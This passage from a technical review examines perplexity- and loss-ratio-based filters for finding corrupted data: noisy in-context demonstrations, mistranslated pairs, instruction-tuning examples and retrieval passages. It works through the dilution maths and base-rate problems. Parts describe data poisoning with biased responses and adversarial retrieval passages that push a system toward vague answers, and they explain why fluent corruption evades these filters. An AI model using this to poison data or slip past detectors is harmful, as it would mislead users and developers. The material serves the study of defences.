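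The filter can also lower accuracy on clean data. On WebQ, accuracy fell from 44.11 to 36.33, probably because the mixture discarded correct answers with unusual scores. Accuracy fell by about one point on NQ and rose slightly on the other two datasets.

Some choices in the experiments make the method look easier to use than it may be. The main results use substitutes from either the same dataset or other datasets, whichever gave better accuracy. This probably matters little, since on NQ and SciQ the results with substitutes from other datasets alone were within a point. It is harder to tell how someone would set up the method for a new dataset, because the appendix lists another threshold for the mixture, from 4.0 for WebQ to 12.5 for SQuAD, without explaining what it does or how Liang and colleagues chose it.

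A small scoring model works nearly as well as a large one. With 60% relevant noise and TopK, filtering with GPT-Neo-1.3B scored 74.00 on SciQ, compared with 75.18 for Llama-2-7B. On NQ, the two models scored 13.80 and 15.64, compared with 12.33 without a filter. Each example needs about 52 loss calculations, but most answers are only a few tokens long, and each experiment took less than half an hour on one GPU.

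### The conflict over Local Perplexity Ranking

Liang and colleagues also reran Local Perplexity Ranking and got very different results from Gao and colleagues. On SciQ with 60% relevant noise and TopK, the method raised accuracy from 49.47 to 56.32 in the original experiment but lowered it from 58.45 to 53.28 in the rerun. Across the rerun's four datasets, three ways of choosing demonstrations and four noise levels, it did worse than no filtering in 46 of 48 comparisons with relevant noise and in 25 of 48 with irrelevant noise.

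Liang and colleagues argue that the method fails when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This cannot explain why it also failed at low noise in the rerun. On SciQ with 20% relevant noise, the method lowered accuracy from 71.44 to 66.38.

The set-ups have much in common. Both studies used the same software library and the same recipe for making noise, but they differed in several ways:

| | Gao and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
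|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B, chat version not specified |
| NQ examples and test questions | 20,000 and 1,000 | 10,000 and 500 |
| Order of the SQuAD prompt | Passage, question, answer | Question, passage, answer |
| WebQ with TopK, no noise or filter | 30.16 | 44.11 |
| SQuAD with TopK, no noise or filter | 56.97 | 34.47 |

The most informative case is WebQ without noise, where both studies used the same prompt format and the same numbers of examples and test questions. Local Perplexity Ranking lowered the TopK score by 0.92 points in the original and by 17.62 in the rerun. There were no errors to detect, so the replacements must have been much less useful in the rerun. The cause may be the model version, the number of demonstrations or the ranking code. Liang and colleagues do not report the number of neighbours or the threshold they used for Local Perplexity Ranking.

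The rerun may also contain a copying error, because its figures for NQ with relevant noise are identical for TopK and another selection method at all four noise levels. A third team would have to repeat the comparison to settle the matter. Until then, the rerun is weak evidence that Local Perplexity Ranking does harm, and the Sample Cleanliness Score's advantage over that method is probably smaller than the tables show.

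### Longer answers

The Sample Cleanliness Score is more likely to miss a wrong answer when the answer is long. On WebQ with 40% relevant noise, Liang and colleagues found that 36% of the wrong answers the score missed had more than seven tokens, compared with 12% of those it caught. The odds of missing a wrong answer were about four times as high for these longer answers. The researchers suggest that longer answers have more complex probability distributions, and propose adjusting the correction for length.

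A more specific cause may be that long answers often repeat words from the question. One of their NQ examples asks who the mother is in the television series *How I Met Your Mother*. The right answer is "Tracy McConnell", and the wrong one is "Barney Stinson is the mother". Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Barney Stinson" has a total loss of 5.2 after the question and 12 without it, a ratio of 0.43. If "is the mother" adds 0.8 to the first loss and 12 to the second, the ratio falls to 6/24, or 0.25. Φ depends only on the question, so it stays the same, and the Sample Cleanliness Score rises by 73% even though the answer is just as wrong.

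### Checking translations in both directions

Translation data offers another way to correct for familiar answers. Here the equivalent of a wrong answer is a sentence paired with something other than its translation. Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora*, trains two translation models on clean data, one in each direction, and scores a German sentence x and an English sentence y by

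|H(y | x) − H(x | y)| + ½ × [H(y | x) + H(x | y)]

where H is the average loss per word. A low score is good. The difference term penalises pairs that are much easier to predict in one direction, and the average term penalises pairs that are hard to predict in both.

Suppose a web page pairs a long German sentence about fishing quotas with "Thank you for your help". The English phrase is so common that its loss given the German may be only 3, but nobody could guess the German sentence from the English, so the loss from English to German might be 7. The score is the difference between the losses, 4, plus their average, 5, which makes 9. A correct but difficult pair with losses of 3 and 3.2 would score only 3.3, although its loss from German to English is also 3.

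Predicting in reverse is closely related to dividing by the answer's own probability. By Bayes' theorem,

P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y) / P(x)

so for a fixed question, as Holtzman and colleagues point out, ranking the answers by pointwise mutual information is the same as ranking them by how well they predict the question. The reverse model therefore corrects for familiar answers without an estimate of how likely the answer is on its own.

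Junczys-Dowmunt tested the method by selecting 100 million words from a very noisy web corpus of a billion and training a translation model on them. A separate check first discarded pairs in the wrong languages, which removed nearly 70% of the candidates. BLEU scores on one of the two test sets were:

| Selection | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Random | 16.2 |
| Language check, then random | 26.6 |
| Language check, then both terms | 35.1 |
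| Language check, then average only | 33.8 |
| Language check, then difference only | 31.7 |
| Both terms without the language check | 15.4 |

A model trained on an existing clean corpus scored 33.9, so the filtered web text was slightly better training data. Both terms helped, but without the language check the method did worse than random selection. Junczys-Dowmunt attributes this to untranslated text, which is easy to predict in both directions because it is identical on both sides. Lists of dates also passed the filter. Adding a version of Moore and Lewis's cross-entropy difference to remove such text raised the score to 36.0. This combination came first in three of the four tasks in a public competition with 48 entries.

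The method would be harder to use for questions and answers. A sentence and its translation contain roughly the same information, so their losses should be similar. But an answer like "1980s" fits thousands of questions, so the question would be hard to predict even from a correct answer.

### When a high ratio marks a useful example

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, use the same loss ratio as Liang and colleagues but keep the examples where it is high. They use it to choose data for instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of instructions and responses. They call the ratio instruction-following difficulty, and reason that if an instruction barely helps the model predict the response, the model has not yet learned to follow that instruction. They discard examples with a ratio above 1, because the instruction makes the response harder to predict and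 probably does not match it.

The researchers first trained LLaMA-7B briefly on 1,000 varied examples, then used it to score the 52,002 examples of the Alpaca dataset. A model trained on the 5% with the highest remaining ratios beat one trained on the whole dataset. Human judges preferred its responses in 49 of 100 comparisons and the other model's in 26. It averaged 52.06 over four benchmarks, compared with 50.21 for the other model, but scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (36.51 versus 41.73).

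Choosing examples with low ratios gave the worst models of all the selection methods compared. Choosing examples with the highest conditional loss also did clearly worse than using all the data. Dividing by the loss of the response alone was therefore essential to the method.

A high ratio can be good here and bad in question answering because the tasks differ. In Alpaca, the most common instruction among the top 5% was to write a story, and among the bottom 5% it was to rewrite a sentence. An instruction to rewrite a sentence contains most of the words of the response, so the ratio is low. A request for a story determines very few of the words in the response, so even an excellent story has a ratio near 1. A short factual question usually has one right answer, so a ratio near 1 is more suspicious.

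The ratio depends both on whether the answer is right and on how far the question determines it. Substitute answers would probably not solve this problem. If a good story has a ratio of 0.95 and unrelated texts average 1.00, the story's Sample Cleanliness Score is only 1.05, about the same as a wrong answer would get.

A cut-off at 1 needs no tuning. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses it to remove mismatched pairs from training data for Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. The cut-off should catch many unrelated answers but few plausible wrong ones. In the worked example, "New York" had a ratio of 0.75, below the cut-off, because a question about a host city makes any large city more likely.

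Different papers also use the name "instruction-following difficulty" for different formulas. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) and *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) both describe a ratio of perplexities. That ratio is the exponential of the difference between the two losses, so it ranks examples in the same order as the difference. The cut-off is 1 under either formula, but the examples just below it may differ.

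Fu and colleagues found that small changes in wording can also shift the score sharply. In an instruction to find the average of four integers, replacing "average" with "mean" made the score drop steeply. Under GPT-2, the instruction changed the log probability of about 22% of response tokens by no more than 0.01, so many tokens add length but contribute almost nothing else to the score. Fu and colleagues therefore leave out the tokens that change least, add small random disturbances to each example several times, and prefer examples whose score stays high and steady. A detector that uses a single loss ratio to find wrong answers may well be just as sensitive to wording.

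Keeping high ratios did not work well for cleaning preference data, in which annotators mark the better of two responses to a prompt. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, removed examples whose preferred response had a ratio above 1, along with a share of those with the lowest ratios. They then trained Llama-3-8B on what was left and had a separate model rate its responses:

| Dataset | No cleaning | High ratios kept | Majority vote of six reward models |
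|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.001 | 3.972 | 7.287 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.843 | 4.253 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 6.244 | 8.478 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.826 | 6.834 |

Keeping the data with high ratios lowered the average rating on all four datasets. But when GPT-4o compared responses directly, the model trained on the cleaned data won or tied more than half the time on three of the four. Another version subtracts the rejected response's ratio from the preferred one's and removes the pairs with the smallest difference. This compares two responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts matter less. It raised the average rating on two datasets and lowered it on the other two. The best ratings came from removing pairs where most of six reward models, which are trained to judge responses, disagreed with the annotator.

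## Why a small error barely moves the average

A wrong answer or a misspelling usually makes only a few tokens harder to predict, but perplexity averages over every token in the text. The simple model in the first section took the rise in average loss, δ, as given, but δ can be calculated from the size of the error and the length of the text. This calculation explains why perplexity easily detects gibberish but usually misses a single wrong word.

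### The dilution formula

Suppose an error adds D nats to the total loss of a text of T tokens, where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The average loss then rises by D/T. In the first section's model, σ is the standard deviation of the average losses of clean texts, and the √2 arises because the variances of the two texts being compared add up. With D/T in place of δ, the formula becomes

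AUROC = Φ( D / (T × σ × √2) )

*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes this model of two bell curves as by far the most common of its kind. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses the same formula to simulate screening results with a chosen AUROC.

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 6, T is 60 and σ is 0.5. An extra loss of 6 means that the token is about 400 times less probable than the one it replaced, but the average loss rises by only 0.1, and the AUROC is 0.56. If the clean text had a perplexity of 20, the corrupted one has 22.1, while clean texts within one standard deviation of 20 range from about 12 to 33.

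Averaging doesn't dilute gibberish in this way, because D grows with the length of the text. If all 60 tokens had an extra loss of 6 nats, the average would rise by 6 nats, or twelve standard deviations. To catch 80% of corrupted texts with a 5% false-positive rate, the average has to rise by about 2.5 standard deviations. In this example, that takes about 12 errors of 6 nats each, or one token in five.

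The standard deviation also depends on length. If token losses vary independently around each text's own level, then

σ² = b² + τ²/T

where τ is the standard deviation of single token losses and b is the standard deviation of the lasting differences between texts, such as topic and style. Longer texts average out the τ part but not the b part. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) gives some evidence for both. When GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B scored text they had generated themselves, the average loss settled towards the model's own entropy as the text grew. When Llama scored two long texts from other sources, the average stayed several standard deviations above the entropy.

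The next table assumes a single error of 6 nats and uses b = 0.35 and τ = 2.79, which are again invented values. The last column shows the share of corrupted texts that a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would catch.

| Tokens scored | Rise in average loss | σ | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 11% |
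| 60 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 7% |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 5% |

The top row could be the conditional loss of a two-token answer, and the 60-token row could be the loss of the same answer scored together with its question. Leaving the question out of the average makes the rise in average loss 30 times larger but σ only four times larger.

Comparing similar examples, as Local Perplexity Ranking does, mainly reduces b. With these numbers, removing b would raise the AUROC for 60 tokens only from 0.56 to 0.58, because most of the remaining variation comes from the question's tokens. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues found only a marginal difference between right and wrong answers, and why ranking neighbours only partly corrected the problem.

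### The cost of scoring fewer tokens

A score based on two tokens is noisy, and the table probably flatters it by giving every error the same size. Suppose D still averages 6 nats but has a standard deviation of 6, so that some wrong answers are easier to predict than the right ones. The corrupted scores then spread more widely than the clean ones, and the general formula is

AUROC = Φ( δ / √(σ₀² + σ₁²) )

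where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the clean and corrupted scores. For the two-token answer, the AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.77. For the 60-token text it stays at 0.56.

Scores for short texts also depend heavily on how the model splits words into tokens. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular verb forms that take two tokens with plural forms that take one. After the early stages of training, the two-token form always had the higher average log probability, presumably because the second piece of a word is easy to predict from the first. Similarly, a wrong answer with token losses of 7 and 0.5 has an average loss of 3.75, which is lower than that of a right one-token answer with a loss of 4. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them would avoid this but penalise long answers.

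Length and style can even make a score rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) tested a different token-level score on a benchmark where right answers typically have three tokens and wrong answers are fluent elaborations of about 15. Averaged over the whole answer, the score had an AUROC below 0.5. Restricting it to names and similar tokens in a short span helped on the datasets where errors were expected to affect token statistics, but the score remained weak on this benchmark.

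Windowed filters have a different drawback, since each extra window is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a filter splits the 60-token text with one 6-nat error into six blocks of ten tokens. For the whole text to have a 5% false-positive rate, each block can raise a false alarm only 0.85% of the time, assuming the blocks are independent. The filter then catches 8% of the corrupted texts, barely more than the 7% caught by whole-text perplexity.

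Measuring perplexity in short windows helps when an error fills a window. The 500-token email in the section on attack strings contained a 20-token string that added 6 nats per token. With the values of b and τ above and a false-positive rate of 5%, whole-text perplexity would catch about 16% of such emails, and ten-token blocks would catch more than 99%. Real filters do less well because token losses do not follow a bell curve. A harmless name or web address can have an extremely high loss, which forces the threshold up.

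A compromise is to average only the worst tokens, wherever they occur. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with scores from an error-detection model rather than perplexity. It scored ten candidate solutions to each problem and chose the one with the lowest score. Averaging over all tokens gave 31.8% accuracy, averaging over the worst 10% gave 34.3%, and a majority vote gave 25.8%. However, the best results came from using only the lowest-scoring token in each solution, the one the detector rated most reliable. Dilution does not explain that result, so it is hard to say how much avoiding dilution contributed to the improvement.

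### When corrupted examples are rare

As the first section showed, even a good detector can flag mostly clean examples when corruption is rare. If 1% of examples are corrupted, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, only about 14% of the examples it flags are corrupted. In the bell-curve model, this detector has an AUROC of 0.96.

The weaker detectors in the table do much worse. At the same false-positive rate, when only the two-token answer is scored, 8% of the flagged examples are corrupted. Scoring all 60 tokens lowers this to 1.5%, hardly better than picking examples at random. A detector that catches 80% of corrupted examples needs a false-positive rate of about 0.8% for half of the examples it flags to be corrupted.

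Security researchers call this problem the base-rate fallacy. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that detecting network intruders requires a very low false-alarm rate, and most later machine-learning systems have improved only slightly on the rates of that time. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected. The developers recommend having analysts check the flagged commands, because a stricter threshold would miss more attacks. For a training set, the equivalent is to inspect the flagged examples instead of deleting them.

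By the same calculation, the detector looks better in experiments with heavy noise than in ordinary use. If 60% of the examples were corrupted, as in some tests on demonstrations, about 96% of the examples it flagged would be corrupted. At 20% noise, the figure would be 80%.

### Surprise is not the size of the error

So far D has stood for the size of an error, but a harmless typo can raise perplexity more than a change that reverses the meaning. In the film example from the first section, taken from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 137 for "This film is good" to 237 when "bad" replaced "good", and to 1,045 when "goodd" did.

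These figures give a rough estimate of D for each change. If each word of the two correctly spelt sentences is one token and GPT-2 scores all four, replacing "good" with "bad" adds about 2.2 nats. If "goodd" takes two tokens, the typo adds about 15. In a 100-token review with an average loss of 3, the reversed verdict raises the average by 0.02 and the typo by 0.12. With the values of b and τ above, σ is 0.45 at this length, so the reversal is about a twentieth of a standard deviation and the typo about a quarter.

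Both changes would be hard to find, but the harmless one is five times more visible than the one that matters. This fits the AUROC of 0.535 that Arora, Huang and He got for film reviews edited to reverse their sentiment. The difference in visibility also suggests that a stricter threshold would not help with such errors, because it would remove misspelt reviews long before the reversed ones.

### Where the extra loss falls

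A score restricted to the wrong word captures all of D only if the error leaves the other tokens' losses unchanged. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one or a few "pivotal" tokens, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". One prompt presents the first sentence as grammatical and the second as ungrammatical, and another prompt swaps them. For each token, they calculated the perplexity (one over its probability) in both prompts and took the difference. They measured how much of the total difference came from the pivotal tokens.

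The study tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. It reports that pivotal tokens explained at most about half of the change on two grammar tests from the BLiMP benchmark. On DUST, a set of ambiguous sentences, they sometimes explained all of it. Some of the remaining change fell on the final full stop, perhaps because the model had expected the sentence to continue.

The limit of one half may come partly from how Prins and colleagues calculate their normalised measure, which is the average share of the pivotal tokens minus the median share of all tokens. The shares of all tokens add up to 1, so two pivotal tokens cannot have an average share above one half, even if they explain everything. Both BLiMP tests have two pivotal tokens per pair, as do two other tests with a similar limit. The researchers also observed changes at the full stop, so their conclusion that other tokens contribute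 is still plausible, but the limit is weak evidence of how much those tokens contribute.

Their use of perplexity for single tokens also gives rare tokens most of the weight. A fall in a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05 raises its perplexity by 18, while a fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises it by 9,000. Both changes add 2.3 nats of loss, so they count equally in a text's average loss. We therefore cannot infer directly from the shares what fraction of D a detector would lose by scoring only the pivotal words.

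Scoring each token alone probably loses some signal, though, because it misses changes in the scores of neighbouring tokens. ONION includes those changes by deleting a word and scoring the rest again.

### A few informative tokens in long texts

Dilution is most extreme in long documents. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked why models with low perplexity on long texts often do badly on tasks that need information from far back. In LongEval, one of their tests, a model must find a number stored in one of many numbered or named lines. Most of the expected answer is a standard phrase that repeats the question, and only the number depends on finding the right line.

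In tests of two models on prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number in the answer closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the other answer tokens hardly correlated with it. Averaging over the whole answer hides this difference because most of its tokens are not part of the number.

Ordinary text does not come with marked answers, so Fang and colleagues select key tokens by comparing two predictions:

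gain = log P(token | full context) − log P(token | last 4,096 tokens)

They keep a token if its gain is above 2, meaning the distant context makes it at least 7.4 times more probable. They also require log P(token | full context) to be above −2, a probability of at least 13.5%, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full context. On LongEval, the gain condition alone identified the answer tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and both conditions together with 98.2%. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2.

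LongPPL is perplexity on the selected tokens. The table gives its correlation with scores on three long-text benchmarks across a range of models. A useful perplexity measure should have a correlation close to −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Tokens in the average | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Weighted by gain | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
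| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Giving key tokens more weight helped much less than dropping the others, perhaps because the others were still so numerous.

Later results are mixed on how badly plain perplexity does. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) also found that average loss fails to track long-text ability, both in pretraining and in later training on long texts. But *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) found a general correlation between perplexity and task performance among methods that use exact attention, which combines information from the text without approximation. On short reasoning texts, scoring only selected tokens can work less well than plain perplexity. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 when comparing reasoning strategies,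 against 0.82 for plain perplexity.

Scoring only selected tokens also makes the average noisy again, because it covers fewer tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that documents with fewer than ten key tokens gave unstable and occasionally extremely large LongPPL values, and excluded those documents. A detector of wrong answers cannot do the same if most answers are short.

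A more serious obstacle to using LongPPL to find corruption is that its selection rule discards tokens that remain improbable with the full context, and a wrong answer is often such a token. If the right number in a document is 45129 but the recorded answer is 71306, the full document makes the wrong digits no easier to predict, so they would probably not count as key tokens. Fang and colleagues want to compare models on clean text, where discarding such tokens removes noise. A corruption detector should select the positions to score regardless of how well the recorded tokens fit, for example by scoring the whole answer.

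### A proof that averaging can hide a mistake

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of the dilution effect for a model that has to copy a string of bits. Given "01010" and a stop symbol, for example, the model should output "01010". Suppose that for every length there is a string the model copies correctly and confidently. Then there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly, even though its perplexity on the correct copy is almost the same as for the strings it gets right. If the model is completely certain on the strings it gets right, its average loss on the correct copies of the others approaches zero as they grow longer.

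The proof has three steps:

1. Take a long string that the model copies correctly, and flip one bit.
2. The prompt has changed in only one place, so the model's predictions hardly change. It outputs the original string, which is now wrong at the flipped bit.
3. Score the correct copy of the changed string. The flipped bit has a high loss, but every other bit has almost the same low loss as before, and the average divides the one high loss by the length of the string.

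If numerical safeguards cap the loss of any one token at 20 nats, the wrong bit adds at most 0.2 nats to the average loss over 100 bits and 0.002 over 10,000. These limits are D/T, where D is the fixed 20-nat cap and T is the number of bits.

The second step relies on a theorem in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). If the last token stays the same, changing a model's output probabilities by a given amount requires altering at least some minimum fraction of the prompt's tokens. This fraction depends on the model but not on the length of the prompt, so in a long enough prompt, altering a single token cannot produce the change.

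The theorem applies to transformers that predict each token from the earlier ones and whose representation of position stays within fixed bounds. This includes models that use the common rotary method but excludes, for example, those that scale attention with the logarithm of the text's length. Veličković and colleagues also assume that the model always outputs its most probable token. With random sampling, their argument still works if errors are rare enough that N × γ is far below 1, where N is the number of bits in the string and γ is the probability that each bit is wrong.

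They tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, Google's 4-billion-parameter model, by prompting it to copy either a string of zeros or the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, the model's output probabilities for the two became more similar. The probability of the zeros stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of the final 1 fell sharply, and the average losses for the two strings converged. The results were noisy because Gemma has trouble counting and sometimes predicted the end of the string too early. A small transformer trained only on copying showed the same trends. Both tests used one simple family of strings, so they illustrate the theorem but do not show how often it matters for ordinary text.

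The theorem concerns a model that is wrong about a correct text, whereas a detector relies on a correct model to find errors in a text. The averaging step applies in both cases, because one high loss among N has the same effect on the average whether the model or the text is wrong. But the theorem proves only that such strings exist at sufficient length. It does not give the AUROC for texts of ordinary length, which depends on σ as well as D/T. It also does not apply to a detector that examines tokens individually, because the flipped bit still has a high loss. Veličković and colleagues make a similar point about LongPPL, which averages over far fewer tokens.

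They also show that choosing the model with the lower perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one. A model that is 70% accurate and always gives its answer a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. One that is 80% accurate but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.93, and so a higher perplexity. To test this in practice, they trained a transformer to say whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved it every 100 training steps. On new strings of similar length, average loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the saved versions. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest average losses.

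This suggests that the scoring model with the lowest perplexity may not be the best detector, especially on unfamiliar text, though perplexity may still rank texts usefully under a single model. If some corrupted examples are available, choosing the scoring model by AUROC would be safer.

A model's insensitivity to small changes in a prompt may hinder detection more than averaging does. If changing one word of a question makes its recorded answer wrong, the model may still assign that answer as high a probability as before, in which case even the conditional loss will not reveal the error. Pasten and colleagues tested a similar case with 100 Python functions, pairing each correct version with one that had a syntax error made by changing a single token, such as "=" to "for". They asked five models whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B reacted to the error in only 21% of the pairs, and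 Phi-4 gave the same answer for both versions every time. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family reacted more often than smaller ones, so a stronger scoring model should help, but no way of averaging the losses can reveal an error that does not affect the scoring model's predictions.

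## Corrupted text that reads well

The calculations in the previous section assume that an error makes a text harder to predict, but fluent corruption may not. If corrupted and clean texts have the same distribution of scores, the AUROC is 0.5, and short windows don't help because no stretch of the text is unusual. If the corrupted texts are easier to predict than the clean ones, the AUROC is below 0.5, and a filter that drops high-perplexity texts removes clean ones first.

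### Why false text can be easy to predict

Truth affects token loss only indirectly, for example when the true statement is also the more common one in the training data. A widespread misconception stated in everyday words can therefore have a lower loss than an obscure fact.

Text written by a language model tends to have an especially low loss, because it consists mostly of tokens to which similar models assign high probability. Suppose a model gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If a generator always picks the most probable word, the average loss is 0.36 (a perplexity of 1.4). If it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, the average loss is 0.80 (a perplexity of 2.2). If a person uses the three words equally often, the average loss is 1.42 (a perplexity of 4.1).

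Text written by one language model can have low perplexity under another, because models trained on similar data make similar predictions. Someone who uses a language model to write corrupted text may therefore get it past a filter for unreadable strings without intending to.

### Biased answers in training data

Developers often buy instruction-tuning data from outside contractors, who could slip in biased responses. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied such responses, for example a summary of a product review that ends by recommending an invented shop. With 25 biased examples, or 0.25% of the training set, the trained model gave biased answers 69.4% of the time on the targeted task. A smaller model trained on the first model's answers did so 76.9% of the time.

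Under Gemma2-27B, the biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, versus 14.1 for benign ones. This corresponds to an average loss about 0.59 nats lower. If σ were 0.5, as in the previous section's first example, the AUROC would be about 0.20.

The benign responses were other examples from the training set and answered different requests, so the comparison does not establish that the bias itself lowered perplexity. A short summary may be easier to predict than a story, with or without an advertisement. But a real filter would process the same mixture of tasks, and with these averages it would probably discard many benign responses before the biased ones.

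### Misleading passages in document collections

Many chatbots fetch passages from a document collection and add them to the prompt before answering. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, measured the perplexity of adversarial passages that make such a system give vague answers. The system does not refuse to answer, but it may claim, for instance, that its sources conflict. The table gives average perplexities under Llama-2-7B, with the reported standard deviations in brackets:

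| Questions | Clean passages | Adversarial passages | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 29.0 (101.1) | 12.2 (2.1) | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA (finance) | 20.1 (13.9) | 11.4 (1.9) | 0.197 |

On Natural Questions, clean passages have a much higher average perplexity than adversarial ones. Yet in slightly more than half of all pairs of one clean and one adversarial passage, the adversarial passage has the higher perplexity. A few clean passages with extremely high perplexity must be raising the average. A high threshold would remove those passages and leave nearly all the adversarial ones.

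The AUROC of 0.760 on HotpotQA looks more promising. In the first section's bell-curve model, a detector with this AUROC would catch 26% of the adversarial passages at a 5% false-positive rate. The real share is probably lower, because the clean scores probably have a long upper tail here too. Their average is slightly above the adversarial average even though most clean passages score lower. A threshold that flags only 5% of clean passages may well be higher than almost every adversarial score. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues also conclude that any effective threshold would flag many legitimate passages.

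### Flagging unusually low perplexity

On FiQA, flagging low scores instead of high ones would raise the AUROC to 0.803. The same change would lower it to 0.452 on Natural Questions and 0.240 on HotpotQA, so one would have to know in advance which direction to use.

Even on FiQA, the filter would raise many false alarms. An AUROC of 0.197 means that, on average, 19.7% of clean passages score lower than a randomly chosen adversarial one. A threshold at that passage's score would catch about half of the adversarial passages and flag about a fifth of the clean ones. If one passage in 1,000 were adversarial, the filter would flag roughly 390 clean passages for every adversarial one it caught.

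Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues warn that such a filter would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. This seems plausible, since careful editing removes the odd wording that raises perplexity. The filter would probably also penalise plain, conventional prose, perhaps including that of many second-language writers, and drafts polished by a model.

Filtering out low-perplexity text could do even more damage to instruction-tuning data. Chaudhari and colleagues note that developers now commonly use language models to write the responses, so low perplexity is normal in these datasets. The filter could therefore discard much of a legitimate dataset.

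On Natural Questions, the adversarial scores are close together, with two standard deviations either side of the average giving a range of 8.0 to 16.4. A filter that flagged only this range would still catch clean passages, because their scores overlap substantially with the adversarial ones, according to Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues. An attacker who knew the range could also vary the writing to avoid it.

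### Perplexity and factual accuracy

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that low perplexity did not predict factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit each example's influence on the model. They then had each version write articles from a title alone. They measured accuracy with FactScore, which splits an article into short claims and calculates the percentage that the original Wikipedia article supports.

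The text from the privately trained model often had lower perplexity but was less accurate. On science topics, the average FactScore was 53.6% with a fairly loose privacy setting and 56.1% without privacy. Many individual texts with low perplexity had low FactScores, and many with high perplexity had high ones. When the title was "AlphaEvolve", the name of an AI system, the privately trained models described a video game. Once a text has introduced a game, sentences about its enemies are easy to predict even though they are false.

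Errors in the automated checker could be hiding a weak relationship. The checker agreed only modestly with human annotators about whether the source supported a claim, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.23 to 0.49. The annotators agreed more with each other, at 0.57 and 0.73.

An earlier study, *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2021), reached a more hopeful conclusion. It started from a few examples in which false claims had higher perplexity than true ones under GPT-2. "Washing hands helps the spread of diseases" scored 201, and the same sentence with "prevents" in place of "helps" scored 97. "All dogs speak English fluently" scored 328, and a sentence saying that Chicago is a US city scored 44. But the true sentences here are commonplace and the false ones are strange, so familiarity explains the scores as well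 as truth does.

Their larger tests support this reading. FEVER is a dataset of claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, so its false claims generally sound ordinary. On a balanced set of 6,666 of these claims, a perplexity threshold with only the claim as input was 56.69% accurate, not far above chance. On 172 scientific claims about COVID-19, it was 73.35% accurate, compared with 58.72% for always choosing the more common label. The false claims in that set include unusual statements, such as the myth that drinking bleach prevents infection.

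### What evidence changes

Lee and colleagues improved these results by placing a relevant piece of evidence before the claim. They average only over the C tokens of the claim:

perplexity = exp( −(1/C) × Σ log p(claim token | evidence, earlier claim tokens) )

This is the exponential of the conditional loss, with evidence in place of the question. They choose a threshold using 2, 10 or 50 labelled claims and do not train the model at all. With 50 labelled claims and the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, the accuracies were:

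| Claims | Most common label | Claim alone | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
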